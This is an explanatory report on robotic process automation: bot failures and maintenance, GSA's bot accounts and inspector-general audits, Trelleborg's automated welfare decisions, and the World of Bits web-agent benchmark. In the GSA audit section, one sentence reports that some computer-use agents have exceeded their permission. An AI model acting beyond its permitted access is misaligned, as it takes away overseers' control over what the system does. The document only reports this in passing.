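A changed business rule is the hardest cause to notice because the screens may not change. If an insurer starts to require approval for a certain scan, a bot built for the old rule will keep submitting claims without it. The hospital finds out weeks later, when the insurer refuses to pay. Sometimes the rule changes the screen as well. In the McKinsey article *Burned by the bots*, Edlich and Sohoni point out that a regulation requiring small changes to a form can disrupt months of work on an almost finished bot.

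An expired password is easier to detect because the bot cannot start. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) lists failed sign-ins, missing folders and full disks as errors that halt a bot. It recommends that a bot log a failed case and continue with the next. This works well for one faulty invoice, but a bot that treats an expired password the same way could mark all 300 invoices in its queue as failed.

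### Where "30 to 50 per cent" comes from

The often-repeated claim that 30 to 50 per cent of first RPA projects fail seems to come from EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016), a short brochure for financial firms. EY wrote that it had "seen as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". The brochure does not give the number of projects, the period or a definition of failure. EY was also selling help with this problem, and it mentions that companies often called it in after a first attempt had failed, so it probably saw more failures than a random sample would contain.

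The brochure's ten common mistakes include leaving the project to the IT department, starting with a process that is too complex, and letting staff drift into other work so that the savings never appear. Changing screens are not on the list. The closest mistake to upkeep is failing to plan who will run the bots once they are live. Even if the percentage were correct, it would not measure how often bots break.

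Later sources stated the claim more firmly. Future of Work Hub, a website that summarised the brochure in August 2016, opened by stating plainly that 30 to 50 per cent of first projects fail. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributes the same range to "an EY study", although the brochure had presented it as the firm's experience.

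Academic papers then dropped the qualifications on this number. Herm, Janiesch and colleagues (2022) write in *A framework for implementing robotic process automation projects* that up to half of initial implementations fail by some estimates, citing a 2019 article. Their abstract omits the word "initial". Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel (2024), in *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation*, cite Herm and colleagues for a failure rate of around 50 per cent among RPA projects in general, which turns an upper limit for first attempts into a typical rate for all projects. The 2019 article may have had a source other than EY, but neither later paper includes its own count of failures.

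Two other consultancies, both with services to sell, reached very different conclusions. KPMG's *Ready, set, fail?* (2018) predicts that most "intelligent automation" projects, which include AI as well as simple bots, will fail. The advisory firm ISG claims in *Automation* that none of its own RPA projects has failed, but that it has rescued many projects that started without its help.

The failure rate of RPA projects depends on what counts as failure. Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* (2017) drew on more than 400 survey responses. RPA met or exceeded expectations for compliance in 92 per cent of answers, but for cost reduction in only 59 per cent. The failure rate is therefore 41 per cent if failure means missing the expected savings, which is in the middle of EY's range, but 8 per cent if it means falling short on compliance. The hospital and the invoicing company are just as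 hard to classify. Both put their bots into service, and one bot replaced most of a department, yet neither organisation wanted another.

### What executives and consultants reported

Edlich and Sohoni spoke to dozens of executives. They don't give a failure rate, but they report that several companies had put their RPA programmes on hold and that some heads of IT had refused to install bots that vendors had been building for months.

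Their reasons are closer to the hospital's experience than to EY's list. Bots need maintenance, upgrades and protection against attack, and the systems they work with often change. A "standard" process can also have many variants. For example, a bot that looks up salaries may fail when an employee goes on maternity leave and a different set of systems takes over.

Savings were also often smaller than planned. If a bot takes over 30 per cent of a department's tasks, costs do not fall by 30 per cent, because each person does many different things. A mining company, one of the article's successes, saved 90 working days a year on two finance tasks, which is about two-fifths of a full-time job and only twice what the hospital saved.

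Kraus and colleagues interviewed six RPA consultants in summer 2021, five from outside firms and one in-house. Three described continual changes to the surrounding applications as a challenge. One said that adapting a bot to changing source data takes so much time that it "can ruin the business case". Another pointed out that a company may pay for both the bot and the employee, who now has less to do. The hospital was in this position because its bot took over only a fifth of one employee's work, so it could not cut the job.

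Six interviews are too few to establish how common these problems are, and consultants may prefer to blame their clients' systems rather than their own work. But the consultants had seen many companies, and their explanation of why bots need repair agrees with McKinsey's and with the two case studies. The evidence for these causes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any of the percentages.

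Some companies have given automated work back to people. *Rolling Back to Manual Work* (2022), another study based on interviews with managers, calls this "re-manualization". But Artur Modliński, who led the research, told Science in Poland that all the managers considered RPA efficient.

### Who repairs the bots

The literature review *Robotic Process Automation* cites earlier work describing bots as cheap to introduce but with maintenance that can be "costly and tedious". A company with 100 bots, each needing four one-day repairs a year, would need 400 working days of repairs annually, nearly two full-time posts. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023) cites research suggesting that organisations very often spend more time on maintenance than on automating further processes.

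Even UiPath acknowledges that many companies underestimate the work that remains after a bot goes live. Part of that work is deciding how quickly a broken bot must be fixed. In The Enterprisers Project's *When Robotic Process Automation (RPA) bots break*, a co-founder of the RPA services firm Digital Workforce explains that customers choose between levels of support. Some can wait until Monday for a fix when a bot fails on Friday, while others start losing business immediately.

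For *Sustainability in Robotic Process Automation*, Daase, Pandey and colleagues interviewed three practitioners about support. One recommended separate teams of developers, who repair the scripts, and controllers, who schedule, start, stop and troubleshoot the bots. A large programme can staff both teams, but the division makes little sense for a bot that saves one day a week. *How to Keep RPA Maintainable?* (2020) proposes guidelines for business units that run their own bots, supported by a central team of specialists.

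### Better selectors and test runs

The cheapest remedy is to build a bot that fewer changes affect. A business manager quoted by The Enterprisers Project recommends finding fields by their labels or using keyboard shortcuts, though the next software release may change the labels. Some RPA products add computer vision to cope with changing screens, according to *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation*.

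A more tolerant selector can match the wrong field. One that accepts any field with "date" in its label still works when "Invoice date" becomes "Date of invoice", but it may also match "Due date". The bot then stops less often but makes more silent mistakes, and for a payment it is usually safer to stop.

Test runs help when the organisation knows that a change is coming. Before a quarterly update, a hospital can run its bot on a test copy of the new record system, using invented patients for whom the correct results are known. The tests should include awkward cases, such as a patient with two policies. Somebody also has to tell the bot's owners about the update. EY recommends a formal procedure for this, and a consultant in the study by Kraus and colleagues advised involving the IT department early because a patch to a finance system can affect the bots. O2 could run a short pilot without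 its IT department, but a company needs that department's help to maintain bots for years.

Insurers, however, have no reason to warn a hospital before redesigning their websites or to provide a test copy. The hospital could look up one known patient on the live site each morning before starting the real cases. This check would reveal many changed screens within a day, but probably not a new rule that applies only to certain treatments.

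Researchers have also tried to automate the cycle of testing and repair. In *AutoRPA* (2026), a language model writes a bot's code, and the system runs it on all the tasks encountered so far. If a task fails, a second model analyses the failure and the first revises the code. After a fixed number of unsuccessful revisions, the system classifies this kind of task as hard to automate with a script. A repaired bot that passes the known tasks may still fail on the next one, so it needs the same caution as an automatically repaired wrapper.

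### Monitoring and its blind spots

A monitoring program can easily count exceptions, but it needs other evidence to find silent failures. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* suggests using the time a bot takes for similar cases. Suppose a bot normally takes 120 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. A common rule in quality control is to investigate any run more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means below 105 or above 135 seconds. A 60-second run may mean that the bot skipped a page, and a 200-second run may mean that an application is slowing down. The method is most useful for a company with more than a hundred automated processes, too many for people to watch individually. It cannot detect a wrong amount that takes as long to type as the right one.

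EY describes "supervisory bots" that monitor critical tasks performed by other bots. Such a bot needs an independent source of information, because it will miss the error if it reads the same wrong field as the first bot. A better check would compare the total value of the signed contracts with the total in the finance system.

People can also check a sample, which works better for measuring errors than for removing them. If 50 of 1,000 invoices are wrong and a reviewer checks 100 at random, she will find about five of the errors and leave about 45. A company that can lose tens of thousands of dollars on one invoice has to check every high-value invoice.

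Without good monitoring, whoever uses a bot's results has to discover that it has failed. One practitioner interviewed by Daase and colleagues said that users are the ones who notice and report a malfunctioning bot. An unattended bot may have no user nearby, so the first person to notice could be a customer who receives the wrong bill.

### Replacing screen steps with an API

The hospital eventually developed a custom API for its bot to use. One of the consultants interviewed by Kraus and colleagues also thought an interface between systems was more stable than the screens. Replacing only some of a bot's steps can still help. If each of 20 steps works 99.5 per cent of the time, the whole run succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 12 of those steps with a single API call that works 99.9 per cent of the time raises the success rate to about 96 per cent.

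But organisations bought bots in large part to avoid this kind of programming. Once an organisation has paid for an API, it may be simpler to drop the bot and write an ordinary program that uses the API. Adding an API also requires the cooperation of whoever controls the system, so a hospital cannot add one to an insurer's website. APIs change as well, though their owners often keep the old version running for a while so that people can update their programs.

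An API would deliver amounts to the finance system more reliably than the screens did, but it would not correct errors caused by a bot misreading a contract or following last year's rules. The invoicing company would still have needed people to add new contract formats and inspect the results.

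## Bots in government: accounts, passwords, audits and responsibility

Anyone inspecting a bot's work first has to know which entries the bot made. A finance system, like a mainframe, records entries under the account that signed in, and the bot may be using a clerk's account.

Rules for user accounts are usually written for people. A bot has no manager, desk or phone to receive sign-in codes, and it can't explain later why it approved something. Its owners therefore have to decide whose account it uses, who looks after the password and who is responsible for its mistakes.

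The General Services Administration (GSA) manages buildings and purchasing for the US government. It is a useful case because its rules for bots and its auditors' findings are public. GSA began using bots in 2018, the year the White House budget office recommended RPA to federal agencies. By December 2022 it had 119 active bots and had retired another 24.

### Three kinds of account

Suppose a government agency has an unattended bot that works at night. It takes invoices that employees have approved and enters each one in the finance system as a payment. One morning a supplier reports that the agency has paid an invoice twice, and an investigator opens the finance system's log.

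If a bot uses an employee's account to enter two payments at two in the morning, the log shows that the employee entered them. An investigator cannot tell from the log whether the employee, the bot or somebody else who knew the password did it. The bot also has all of the employee's permissions, including those it doesn't need, and it stops working when the employee changes the password or leaves the agency.

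A shared service account belongs to a system or a team, so the bot keeps working when an employee leaves. But the log shows only a name such as "finance-service", which several bots and administrators may use. According to GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), some agencies run bots on shared accounts because the teams that build them cannot get individual accounts.

The third choice is to give the bot its own identity. GSA suggests using the department's function as the first name and "DW" (for digital worker) plus a number as the last name. The log then shows that "Finance DW03" entered both payments. The agency can limit this account to what the bot needs and close it without affecting anyone else. The agency also has to record which people are responsible for the bot, so that investigators know whom to ask about what it did.

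Under GSA's own internal rules, *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023), attended bots use the account of the employee who runs them, while unattended bots have their own accounts. An attended bot's use of an employee's account is easier to defend than a bot's use of Maria's account at night, because the employee started the bot and can watch it. But the log still does not separate the employee's typing from the bot's. Several unattended bots may share an account if they need the same permissions, in which case the investigator also needs the RPA platform's log to find out which bot made the payment. A bot that needs more than an ordinary user's permissions must have a separate account.

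### How much control a bot needs

A bot that copies public statistics into a map needs less supervision than one that pays suppliers. GSA's playbook therefore includes a table for scoring digital workers on six factors. The playbook is guidance that agencies can adapt, not official policy. It defines a digital worker as software that uses AI or makes autonomous decisions. A scripted payment bot does neither, but five of the six factors apply to it equally well, and the sixth adds nothing to its score.

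The payment bot could score as follows, if some of its suppliers are self-employed people whose social security numbers appear on the screen:

| Factor | The payment bot | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Unattended | 10 |
| Most sensitive data | Personal information | 55 |
| Network access | Internal network only | 5 |
| Effect of its output | Affects outside organisations | 25 |
| Account permissions | Ordinary user | 10 |
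| Acts on its own insights | No, it follows fixed rules | 0 |
| **Total** | | **105** |

A score of 91 or more puts the bot in the highest of four levels, Critical. If the agency hid the personal information from the bot, that factor would fall from 55 points to 5 and the total would fall to 55, in the second-lowest level, Moderate. Removing one field from the screen could therefore be cheaper than adding the controls for a Critical bot.

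The table has no factor for the amount of money a bot handles. A bot that pays out $5 million a night gets the same score as one that pays out $500, unless the agency decides that the payments are critical to its mission and raises the points for output from 25 to 90. An agency that adapts the table for payment bots would benefit from adding a factor for the largest sum a bot could lose before anyone noticed.

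A bot at the Moderate level or above should have a sponsor and a custodian. The sponsor is a federal employee who is responsible for the bot's compliance with the rules, decides who has access to it and answers questions from the agency's leaders. The custodian, who may be a contractor, manages the bot from day to day, changes its password and monitors its inputs and outputs. For a Critical bot, GSA suggests a sponsor as senior as the chief information officer, and both people should confirm their responsibility every six months. If somebody checks these confirmations, they prevent a bot from running for years under the name of someone who has changed jobs.

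### The payment bot's controls

The agency first stores the bot's password in a vault, a program that changes passwords regularly. The vault supplies the password when the bot signs in, so the developer does not have to write it into the script, where anyone with a copy could read it. GSA uses a commercial vault for its unattended bots. Its attended bots rely on the password store built into Windows, which is weaker because any program running under the employee's account can read it.

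GSA's playbook is inconsistent about how a Critical bot should sign in. One part allows only cryptographic keys held in hardware, while another requires such bots' passwords to be changed at least every 90 days. An agency has to settle this before it builds the bot, since an old finance system may accept only passwords.

The next control is least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions its work requires. The payment bot needs to read approved invoices and create payments, but it does not need to change suppliers' bank details. If it could also change those details, a mistake in the script or a dishonest developer could send a supplier's money to the wrong account. GSA's reviewers check permissions against a video of the bot at work and a copy of its workflow. If neither includes the page for bank details, the bot should not be able to open it.

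Separation of duties means that no one person controls every stage of a transaction. A bot may enter a payment, for example, but a person or another system releases it. The same principle applies to building and approving the bot. At GSA, a developer writes the script, a manager from the business side approves the design and a security officer reviews the finished bot. The security officer can approve a simple bot alone. A bot is complex if the answer to any of the risk questions is "yes", and it then also needs approval from a security manager and from the owners of every system it will use.

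The reviewers need the workflow as well as the video, because a video of ten ordinary payments would not show a branch in the script that treats one supplier's invoices differently. A reviewer who read every branch of the workflow would find it.

The same people have to consider later changes. GSA's rules require new approval before a bot connects to another system, for example if the payment bot needs to look up exchange rates on another agency's system. The rules also require a new review of any change that affects the bot's approved security. Replacing a selector after a button moves probably would not require that review. Raising the bot's payment limit from $10,000 to $100,000 might not either, although it would make the largest possible error ten times as expensive. A payment bot therefore also needs a rule for changes to its business logic.

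Once the bot is working, the agency needs logs from both the finance system and the RPA platform. For the double payment, the finance log might show that Finance DW03 saved the first payment at 02:11 and the second at 02:14. The platform's log might show that the finance system froze at 02:11 and that the bot then retried the invoice. Together, the logs would show that the bot retried without checking whether the first payment had gone through. If the bot had used Maria's account, the investigator would first have had to rule out that Maria made the payments herself.

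Logs can also help people notice a problem before a supplier does. GSA asks developers of unattended bots to record, where practical, how long a run should take, how often the bot should run and how many files it usually reads and writes. If the payment bot normally enters 300 payments in 40 minutes, a run with 3,000 payments should raise an alarm.

Updates to the finance system can break the bot or change what it is allowed to do. A new version might combine two user roles, so that everyone who can create payments can now edit suppliers too. A test of the bot's usual work would not reveal this, so somebody has to check its permissions separately after each major update.

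When the agency replaces the payment bot, it has to stop the script. GSA also recommends archiving the bot's logs, disabling its accounts, removing its access to every system and documenting each step. The custodian and the developer may also have access that they received for the bot and no longer need.

### The 240,000 hours

GSA's Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency independently, examined the bots twice. Its first audit, from November 2023, was about savings. GSA had written in its financial report for 2020 that more than 70 bots saved it over 240,000 working hours a year. At 2,000 hours per employee, that is the work of 120 people.

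The auditors concluded that GSA lacked evidence for this claim. It had not confirmed with the people who used the bots how many hours the bots saved. It also did not track what each bot cost, so nobody could calculate whether the programme saved money.

The claim works out to about 3,400 hours per bot. GovCIO Media & Research's *GSA's RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption* quotes the programme's manager giving the same average for 75 automations. Both numbers came from the programme, so the match does not confirm the figure.

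An estimate of hours saved can easily be too high. If a bot handles 12,000 forms a year and its developers assume that a clerk needs ten minutes for each, they will estimate a saving of 2,000 hours. If clerks really needed four minutes, the bot saves only 800. A bot that produces a weekly report nobody used to write may save no hours, however long the report would have taken a person. Asking the users would reveal both errors.

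The US housing department, HUD, reported that 14 bots saved 13,644 hours a year. Its inspector general counted the hours and found seven distinct bots that saved 1,015, according to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023). The average per bot was 145 hours, or less than four working weeks, rather than about 975. HUD's programme was much smaller than GSA's, so its result cannot be used to correct the 240,000-hour figure, but it shows how wrong such claims can be.

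The finding was awkward for GSA because it had been encouraging other agencies to use bots. In 2019 it founded the Federal RPA Community of Practice, which grew to more than 1,400 members. The group's *RPA Playbook* lists Gerard Badorrek, GSA's chief financial officer, as chair. His office also built most of GSA's bots for other departments and had to respond to the audit.

The auditors recommended that GSA track the cost of developing each bot and measure the hours saved in a way others could check. GSA acknowledged the recommendations. For the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026), the auditors examined documents, did limited tests of the new procedures and concluded that GSA had taken appropriate action, which closed the matter in June 2026. The review covers how GSA measures savings now but gives no corrected figure for 2020.

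### Controls that nobody carried out

The second audit, the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), compared the agency's security rules with what its staff did. Between October 2022 and March 2024, the auditors interviewed staff, examined the records of all 24 retired bots and read the security plans for the 16 computer systems that 20 of the 119 active bots used. They chose those 20 by judgement, so the rates they found are not reliable estimates for all GSA systems.

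GSA's rules required three kinds of monitoring that did not take place. The programme never developed the required alarm for bots that read or moved more data than they should. Custodians had to review the bots' logs every week but did not have access to them. The programme was also supposed to review each bot once a year and did not.

Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic, and in February 2023, four months after the audit began, GSA removed all three. The managers had a point about the workload, since weekly reviews of 119 logs would take about 1,550 hours a year if each took fifteen minutes. An automatic alarm would have needed far less labour, but GSA dropped that requirement too. The revised rules still have a heading for an annual review, but the only yearly task under it is to review the bot's privacy assessment. Developers still describe the bot's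 expected behaviour where practical, but the rules no longer require anyone to compare that description with what the bot does.

A system's security plan lists its connections and how the agency protects them, so somebody responsible for the finance system should be able to learn from it which bots sign in. None of the 16 plans described the bots' access in the way GSA's rules required, and seven did not mention bots at all. Ten failed to list and authorise the bots' accounts. When the auditors pointed this out, GSA replaced the requirement with a list of "suggested actions".

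Part of the problem was a dispute over who should ensure that the plans were up to date. The rules gave this job to the RPA programme, but its security staff said that it was beyond their responsibilities, resources and authority, and that the staff of each system should decide. However, the staff of a finance system may not know that a bot has started using it, whereas the RPA programme keeps a list of bots. Two senior security officials later agreed that the programme should track the updates.

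GSA's policy is to tell account managers within 14 days when somebody no longer needs an account. Of the 56 custodians assigned to retired bots, 55 still had access after 14 days. In one case, seven custodians kept access for almost ten months to a bot that had handled personal data such as social security numbers. Eight custodians still had access when the auditors checked, and GSA then removed it promptly. GSA had never removed the access of the 13 developers. The programme's director explained that when the programme began, nobody had considered how to retire a bot.

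The audit does not describe any theft or leak through these accounts. It found that GSA had made such misuse possible and could not always prove when it had removed the risk, because managers had requested some removals informally.

GSA agreed with all seven recommendations but only part of the finding. It replied that its 14-day rule applied only to notifying account managers, and that disabling retired bots reduced the risk. Disabling a bot stops anyone from running it, but the developers could still get into the systems and data the bots had used, so the main concern remains.

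GSA also objected to a warning that a bot could delete thousands of records before anyone noticed, saying that its controls made this technically impossible. The auditors answered that they were describing a general risk, taken from the Federal RPA Community of Practice's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), and were not claiming that it had happened. GSA added that a bot cannot delete data unless somebody has programmed it to. That is an advantage over computer-use agents, some of which have exceeded their permission, but a scripted bot programmed to delete records can still delete the wrong one.

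GSA promised to restore the requirement for security plans. As of April 2026, the GSA Office of Inspector General still listed four of the seven recommendations as open. Those four were to assess the rules fully, create a way to enforce them and carry out two reviews of the plans for systems that bots already used. The three closed recommendations dealt with approving new bots and removing access to retired ones.

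### Trelleborg: a bot that decides on welfare

A payment bot carries out decisions that people have already made, but in 2017 Trelleborg, a Swedish town of about 40,000 people, let a bot make some decisions itself. It was the first municipality in Sweden to fully automate decisions in its social services, and it introduced the bot to staff as a digital colleague called Ernst.

The bot handles applications for financial aid, which helps people who cannot pay for basics such as food and rent. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020) describes the process. A first-time applicant meets a caseworker and then has to reapply every month. If she does so online, the bot compares her income and expenses with the previous month's and checks data from seven agencies, including tax records and student loans. It then applies its rules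 to reach a yes or a no. If her situation has changed significantly, the bot passes the application to a caseworker instead.

In 2020 the bot decided about one in three repeat applications. Caseworkers decided the rest, which involved circumstances the software could not handle. A decision that used to take up to two days could take less than a minute. The number of caseworkers handling applications fell from eleven to three.

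Eleonore Schlyter, who spoke for the municipality, said the main aim was to let staff spend their time meeting people instead of handling documents. She argued that every applicant still received an individual assessment, because a caseworker met them at the start and a person looked at anything new. The municipality also paid out less in aid, but this does not show that the bot made better or stricter decisions. In a presentation of the Trelleborg model, Schlyter described a wider shift in focus from the right to support to getting people into work, which could also have reduced payments.

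Her argument about individual assessment depends on what counts as new. Suppose an applicant's income and rent are the same as last month, but her child has become seriously ill. If the form has no place for this, the bot finds no change and applies the usual rule. A caseworker who spoke to her might learn of the illness and allow for extra costs. Inger Grahn, a local union representative in Kungsbacka, another Swedish town, similarly doubted that any algorithm could consider individual cases closely enough to follow the law, especially for children with special needs.

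In 2018, Kungsbacka decided to copy the Trelleborg model, and 12 of its 16 social workers left their jobs in protest, though some later returned. They objected to more than the bot, which Kungsbacka had still not fully introduced by early 2020. The model also moved financial aid from the social services department to the department for work, and staff feared that they would overlook problems in applicants' families.

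Lupita Svensson, a researcher in social work at Lund University, questioned whether a bot would be impartial. Municipalities told her that their bots followed the social workers' own procedures, so the bots could also copy the workers' assumptions. UiPath, whose software Trelleborg used, also says in its marketing that employees showed the developers how they would decide, especially when they approved a payment, and that the developers automated this. Svensson also argued that turning the law into code changes the aid itself, because the law originally told social workers not to generalise. But she noted that people had already been moving decisions towards general rules for 20 years, so the bot continued that change.

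### The dispute over the code

Simon Vinge, chief economist at a union for social workers and other professionals, asked Trelleborg in June 2018 how the bot made its decisions. He was not satisfied with the answer, and in September 2019 he complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises Swedish authorities. He then received some screenshots and a flowchart. Trelleborg maintained that it had provided everything he asked for, but Vinge said he still didn't know what would cause the bot to refuse an application.

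The journalist Freddi Ramel asked for the source code. Trelleborg first said the code was not an official document, then argued in court that it was a trade secret. The court ruled it was an official document, so Trelleborg had to release it. The ruling mattered for public access because a municipality could otherwise hide the rules for its decisions by having a company write them.

The code was much less useful than the ruling might suggest. Trelleborg released 127 files containing 136,000 lines of rules, some of them apparently old and unused, and the code also interacted with other software. AlgorithmWatch could reconstruct only a tentative outline of the decisions, and Vinge considered the system as opaque as before.

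When a bot refuses an applicant, she needs an explanation that combines her figures with the rule it applied. For example, she needs to know that the bot counted an income of 9,400 kronor against allowed costs of 9,100, and that the income included a tax refund she has already repaid. She can then point out the error. The source code would not contain her figures, and a log of her case without the rule would not explain why the refund counted. A scripted bot can give the full explanation in one sentence because each refusal follows from a rule that a person wrote.

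The files did contain the names and social security numbers of about 250 other people, apparently residents who had been in contact with the welfare service. The data seems to have been in the code since 2017, where subcontractors could see it, and nobody removed it before the release. Journalism++'s *Algorithm investigations*, a list of articles by the journalists who examined the code, includes one about Trelleborg reporting the leak. If someone other than the developer had read the workflow, as in GSA's review, they might have found the names before the bot went into service.

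Access to code matters most when someone challenges a decision in court. In an account published by FEPS, an applicant describes losing a case about an algorithm that allocated places. The court expected her to prove that the code was unlawful, although she did not have it and could only infer its rules from the results. The algorithm was not an RPA bot, but someone challenging a bot's decision would face the same difficulty.

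### Who answers for a bot's decision

The agency can usually trace responsibility for the double payment through the bot's documents. If the design did not require a check for an existing payment, the manager who approved the design made the mistake. If the design required the check but the script left it out, the developer made the mistake and the reviewer missed it. If the platform had been reporting frozen screens for weeks, the custodian should have acted. In every case, the sponsor answers to the supplier and the agency's leaders, so the supplier does not have to wait for the agency to settle who was at fault.

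GSA's rules made one group responsible for security plans, but that group believed the job belonged to others, and no one did it. GSA also required custodians to review logs they could not open. Naming someone in the rules helps only if that person accepts the job, has the authority and means to do it, and has to account for it regularly.

Trelleborg's case is harder because people can disagree about the right decision. An investigator can compare a payment with its invoice, but a complete log cannot show whether a family's situation deserved an exception. Swedish law let a municipal committee make the decision or delegate it to an employee. Trelleborg and its lawyers believed that this allowed a bot to decide. According to AlgorithmWatch, every other body that had considered the question by 2020 disagreed. State agencies did not have this problem because a 2018 change in the law allowed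 them to automate decisions. The national government began an inquiry into automated decisions by municipalities in January 2020, more than two years after Trelleborg's bot started work.

A municipality could try to avoid the legal problem by having a caseworker approve each of the bot's decisions. Her name would then appear in the record, and she would be formally responsible. But at 200 decisions an hour, she would have 18 seconds for each, enough to confirm that a form is complete but not to find out that a child is ill.

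## World of Bits: a benchmark for agents that learn to use web pages

The bots described so far followed steps that people had written. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues from Stanford University and the AI company OpenAI instead trained agents through imitation and reward to use web pages. They needed tasks that an agent could repeat thousands of times and a program could score, so they created a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks on which researchers can compare agents. Its three sets are MiniWoB, which consists of small artificial web pages; FormWoB, which consists of forms on recorded copies of real websites; and QAWoB, which consists of questions that people answered by using real sites.

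### Earlier work with Windows help articles

Before World of Bits, Branavan, Chen and colleagues had already used reward to train a program to operate a screen. Their 2009 paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, described a program that learned to carry out Microsoft's help articles in Windows 2000. It read an instruction such as "click Run", looked for a matching object on the screen and clicked it. An article took about ten actions on average, with about 27 choices for each action. Windows ran in a virtual machine, so the researchers could quickly restore it for another attempt.

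The program assigned a probability to each possible action a in the current state s:

p(a | s) = exp(θ · φ(s, a)) / Σ exp(θ · φ(s, a′))

Here φ(s, a) is a list of 4,438 features, such as whether an object is visible and how closely its label matches a word in the instruction. The weights θ determine how much each feature counts, and the sum covers every possible action a′. After carrying out an article's instructions, the program adjusted the weights in proportion to the reward, so that a positive reward made the actions it had chosen more probable and a negative reward made them less probable. This is called a policy gradient method.

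It was hard to check automatically whether the user's problem had been fixed, so Branavan and colleagues used a rougher test. If no word in the article's next sentence matched any object on the screen, the program had probably made a mistake earlier, and it received a reward of −1. Otherwise it received a positive reward, which was larger if it had used more of the article's words and smaller if it had taken more actions. This test can miss mistakes. For example, if the next sentence mentions an OK button, many wrong windows will also contain a match.

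With this reward alone, the program got every action right in 15 of 40 test articles. It got 21 articles fully right when people had marked the correct actions in all 70 training articles, and 19 when they had marked only 20 of the 70. Simply left-clicking whatever objects the text named worked for four. The rough reward therefore saved a lot of manual work, although even the best version failed on almost half the articles.

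### What the agent receives and what it can do

World of Bits was part of OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), a platform that connects an agent to a remote desktop. The agent receives pictures of the screen and sends back mouse and keyboard events, while a separate connection delivers the reward. In principle, the agent can operate any program that a person can, without needing an API.

People and agents can use the same desktop, so researchers can compare their scores on the same task and record demonstrations by saving the data sent over the connection. However, the page doesn't pause while the agent chooses an action. OpenAI measured an average delay over the public internet of about 150 milliseconds between a change on the screen and the agent's response taking effect, compared with about 250 milliseconds for a person's reactions.

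In World of Bits, the agent also receives the DOM, the tree of elements that selectors search. The DOM supplies the text on the page as characters, so the agent does not have to learn to read letters from pixels. One attempt at a task is called an episode, and it has these parts:

- The state is everything in the browser at a given moment, including code that the agent cannot see, such as the program that checks its answer.
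- The observation is what the agent receives, namely the instruction, the pixels and the DOM.
- An action is a mouse or keyboard event, such as moving the pointer to a certain position, pressing the mouse button or typing a letter.
- The reward is 0 until the episode ends, when the checking program awards a value between −1 and 1.

### One MiniWoB task from start to finish

A MiniWoB page is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with the instruction at the top and the task below. The first release had 80 tasks, ranging from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a simulated email program. OpenAI compared the set to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers often use to try out image-recognition methods before moving on to harder images. Further tasks, such as buying a ticket and finding someone in a phone book, were originally withheld from download to serve as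 a hidden test.

The Farama Foundation, a non-profit organisation that maintains software for reinforcement learning, now looks after the tasks. Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* demonstrates one with two buttons. The instruction is "Click button ONE.", and the page has this structure:

```
body
  div
    div
      button  "ONE"
      button  "TWO"
```

An episode could run as follows. The times are invented, but the final reward agrees with Farama's example.

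```
0.0 s   page and instruction appear     reward 0
1.4 s   pointer moves onto ONE          reward 0
1.9 s   mouse button goes down          reward 0
2.0 s   mouse button comes up           reward 0.8, episode ends
```

A correct click earns 1 point, which the checking program multiplies by the fraction of the time limit left. With a ten-second limit, a correct click after t seconds earns 1 − t/10, so a two-second delay lowers the score by 0.2 points. Clicking TWO earns −1 no matter how quickly the agent clicks. In some tasks, a partly correct answer earns part of a point.

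The penalty for slowness can favour an agent that makes more mistakes. Suppose one agent clicks after one second and is right 90 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71. Another takes three seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.615. The first agent scores higher although it makes twice as many mistakes. A company whose invoicing errors can cost tens of thousands of dollars would be better off with the second.

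According to Farama Foundation's *Reward*, most later papers dropped both the penalty for slowness and partial credit. They score an episode as 1 for success and −1 for anything else. On that scale, the careful agent scores 0.90 and the fast one 0.80, which reverses their original ranking. Average rewards from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same scoring rule.

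### FormWoB and recorded websites

Real websites are harder to use for training. They change, so an agent that fails today may be facing a different page from the one it learned on. An agent that tries actions at random could also send thousands of requests to an airline's website or buy a ticket. Shi and colleagues solved both problems by recording the traffic between the browser and the website.

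To load a page, a browser sends the website requests, each containing an address and sometimes data from a form. The website answers each request with a response, such as the page's HTML or an image. While a person demonstrates a task, a recording program stores each request with its response. During training, the browser receives these stored responses instead of contacting the website, so the agent can repeat the task as often as necessary.

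FormWoB used this method for flight searches. The agent receives a list of details, such as the departure city and the date, and has to enter them in the airline's form. A recording suits this task because typing in a field or ticking a box often needs no response from the website once the page has loaded. The checking program can also score the completed form without search results.

The Farama Foundation's *Environments List* includes versions of these tasks for Alaska Airlines and American Airlines. The reward is the fraction of the details that the agent entered correctly, or −1 if it left a required field empty or went to another page. An agent that gets four of five details right earns 0.8. This partial credit helps with training because a nearly correct attempt earns more than a mostly wrong one, but it overstates how useful the attempt was, since a search for the wrong day doesn't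 help the traveller.

A recording contains only the site's responses to requests made during recording. Suppose the demonstrator searched for flights from Boston to New York on 12 May, and the agent searches for flights from Boston to Chicago on the same day. The live site would return a list of flights, but the recording contains no response to that search, so the replay program can only report an error or end the attempt. The agent may therefore score lower than it would on the live site, since it cannot complete the task in a correct way that no demonstrator used.

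Recording more searches helps, but the number of possible searches grows quickly. Twenty cities make 380 pairs of departure and destination, and 30 possible dates bring the total to 11,400. The agent also gets little practice in recovering from mistakes, because the page a wrong click would have opened may not be in the recording.

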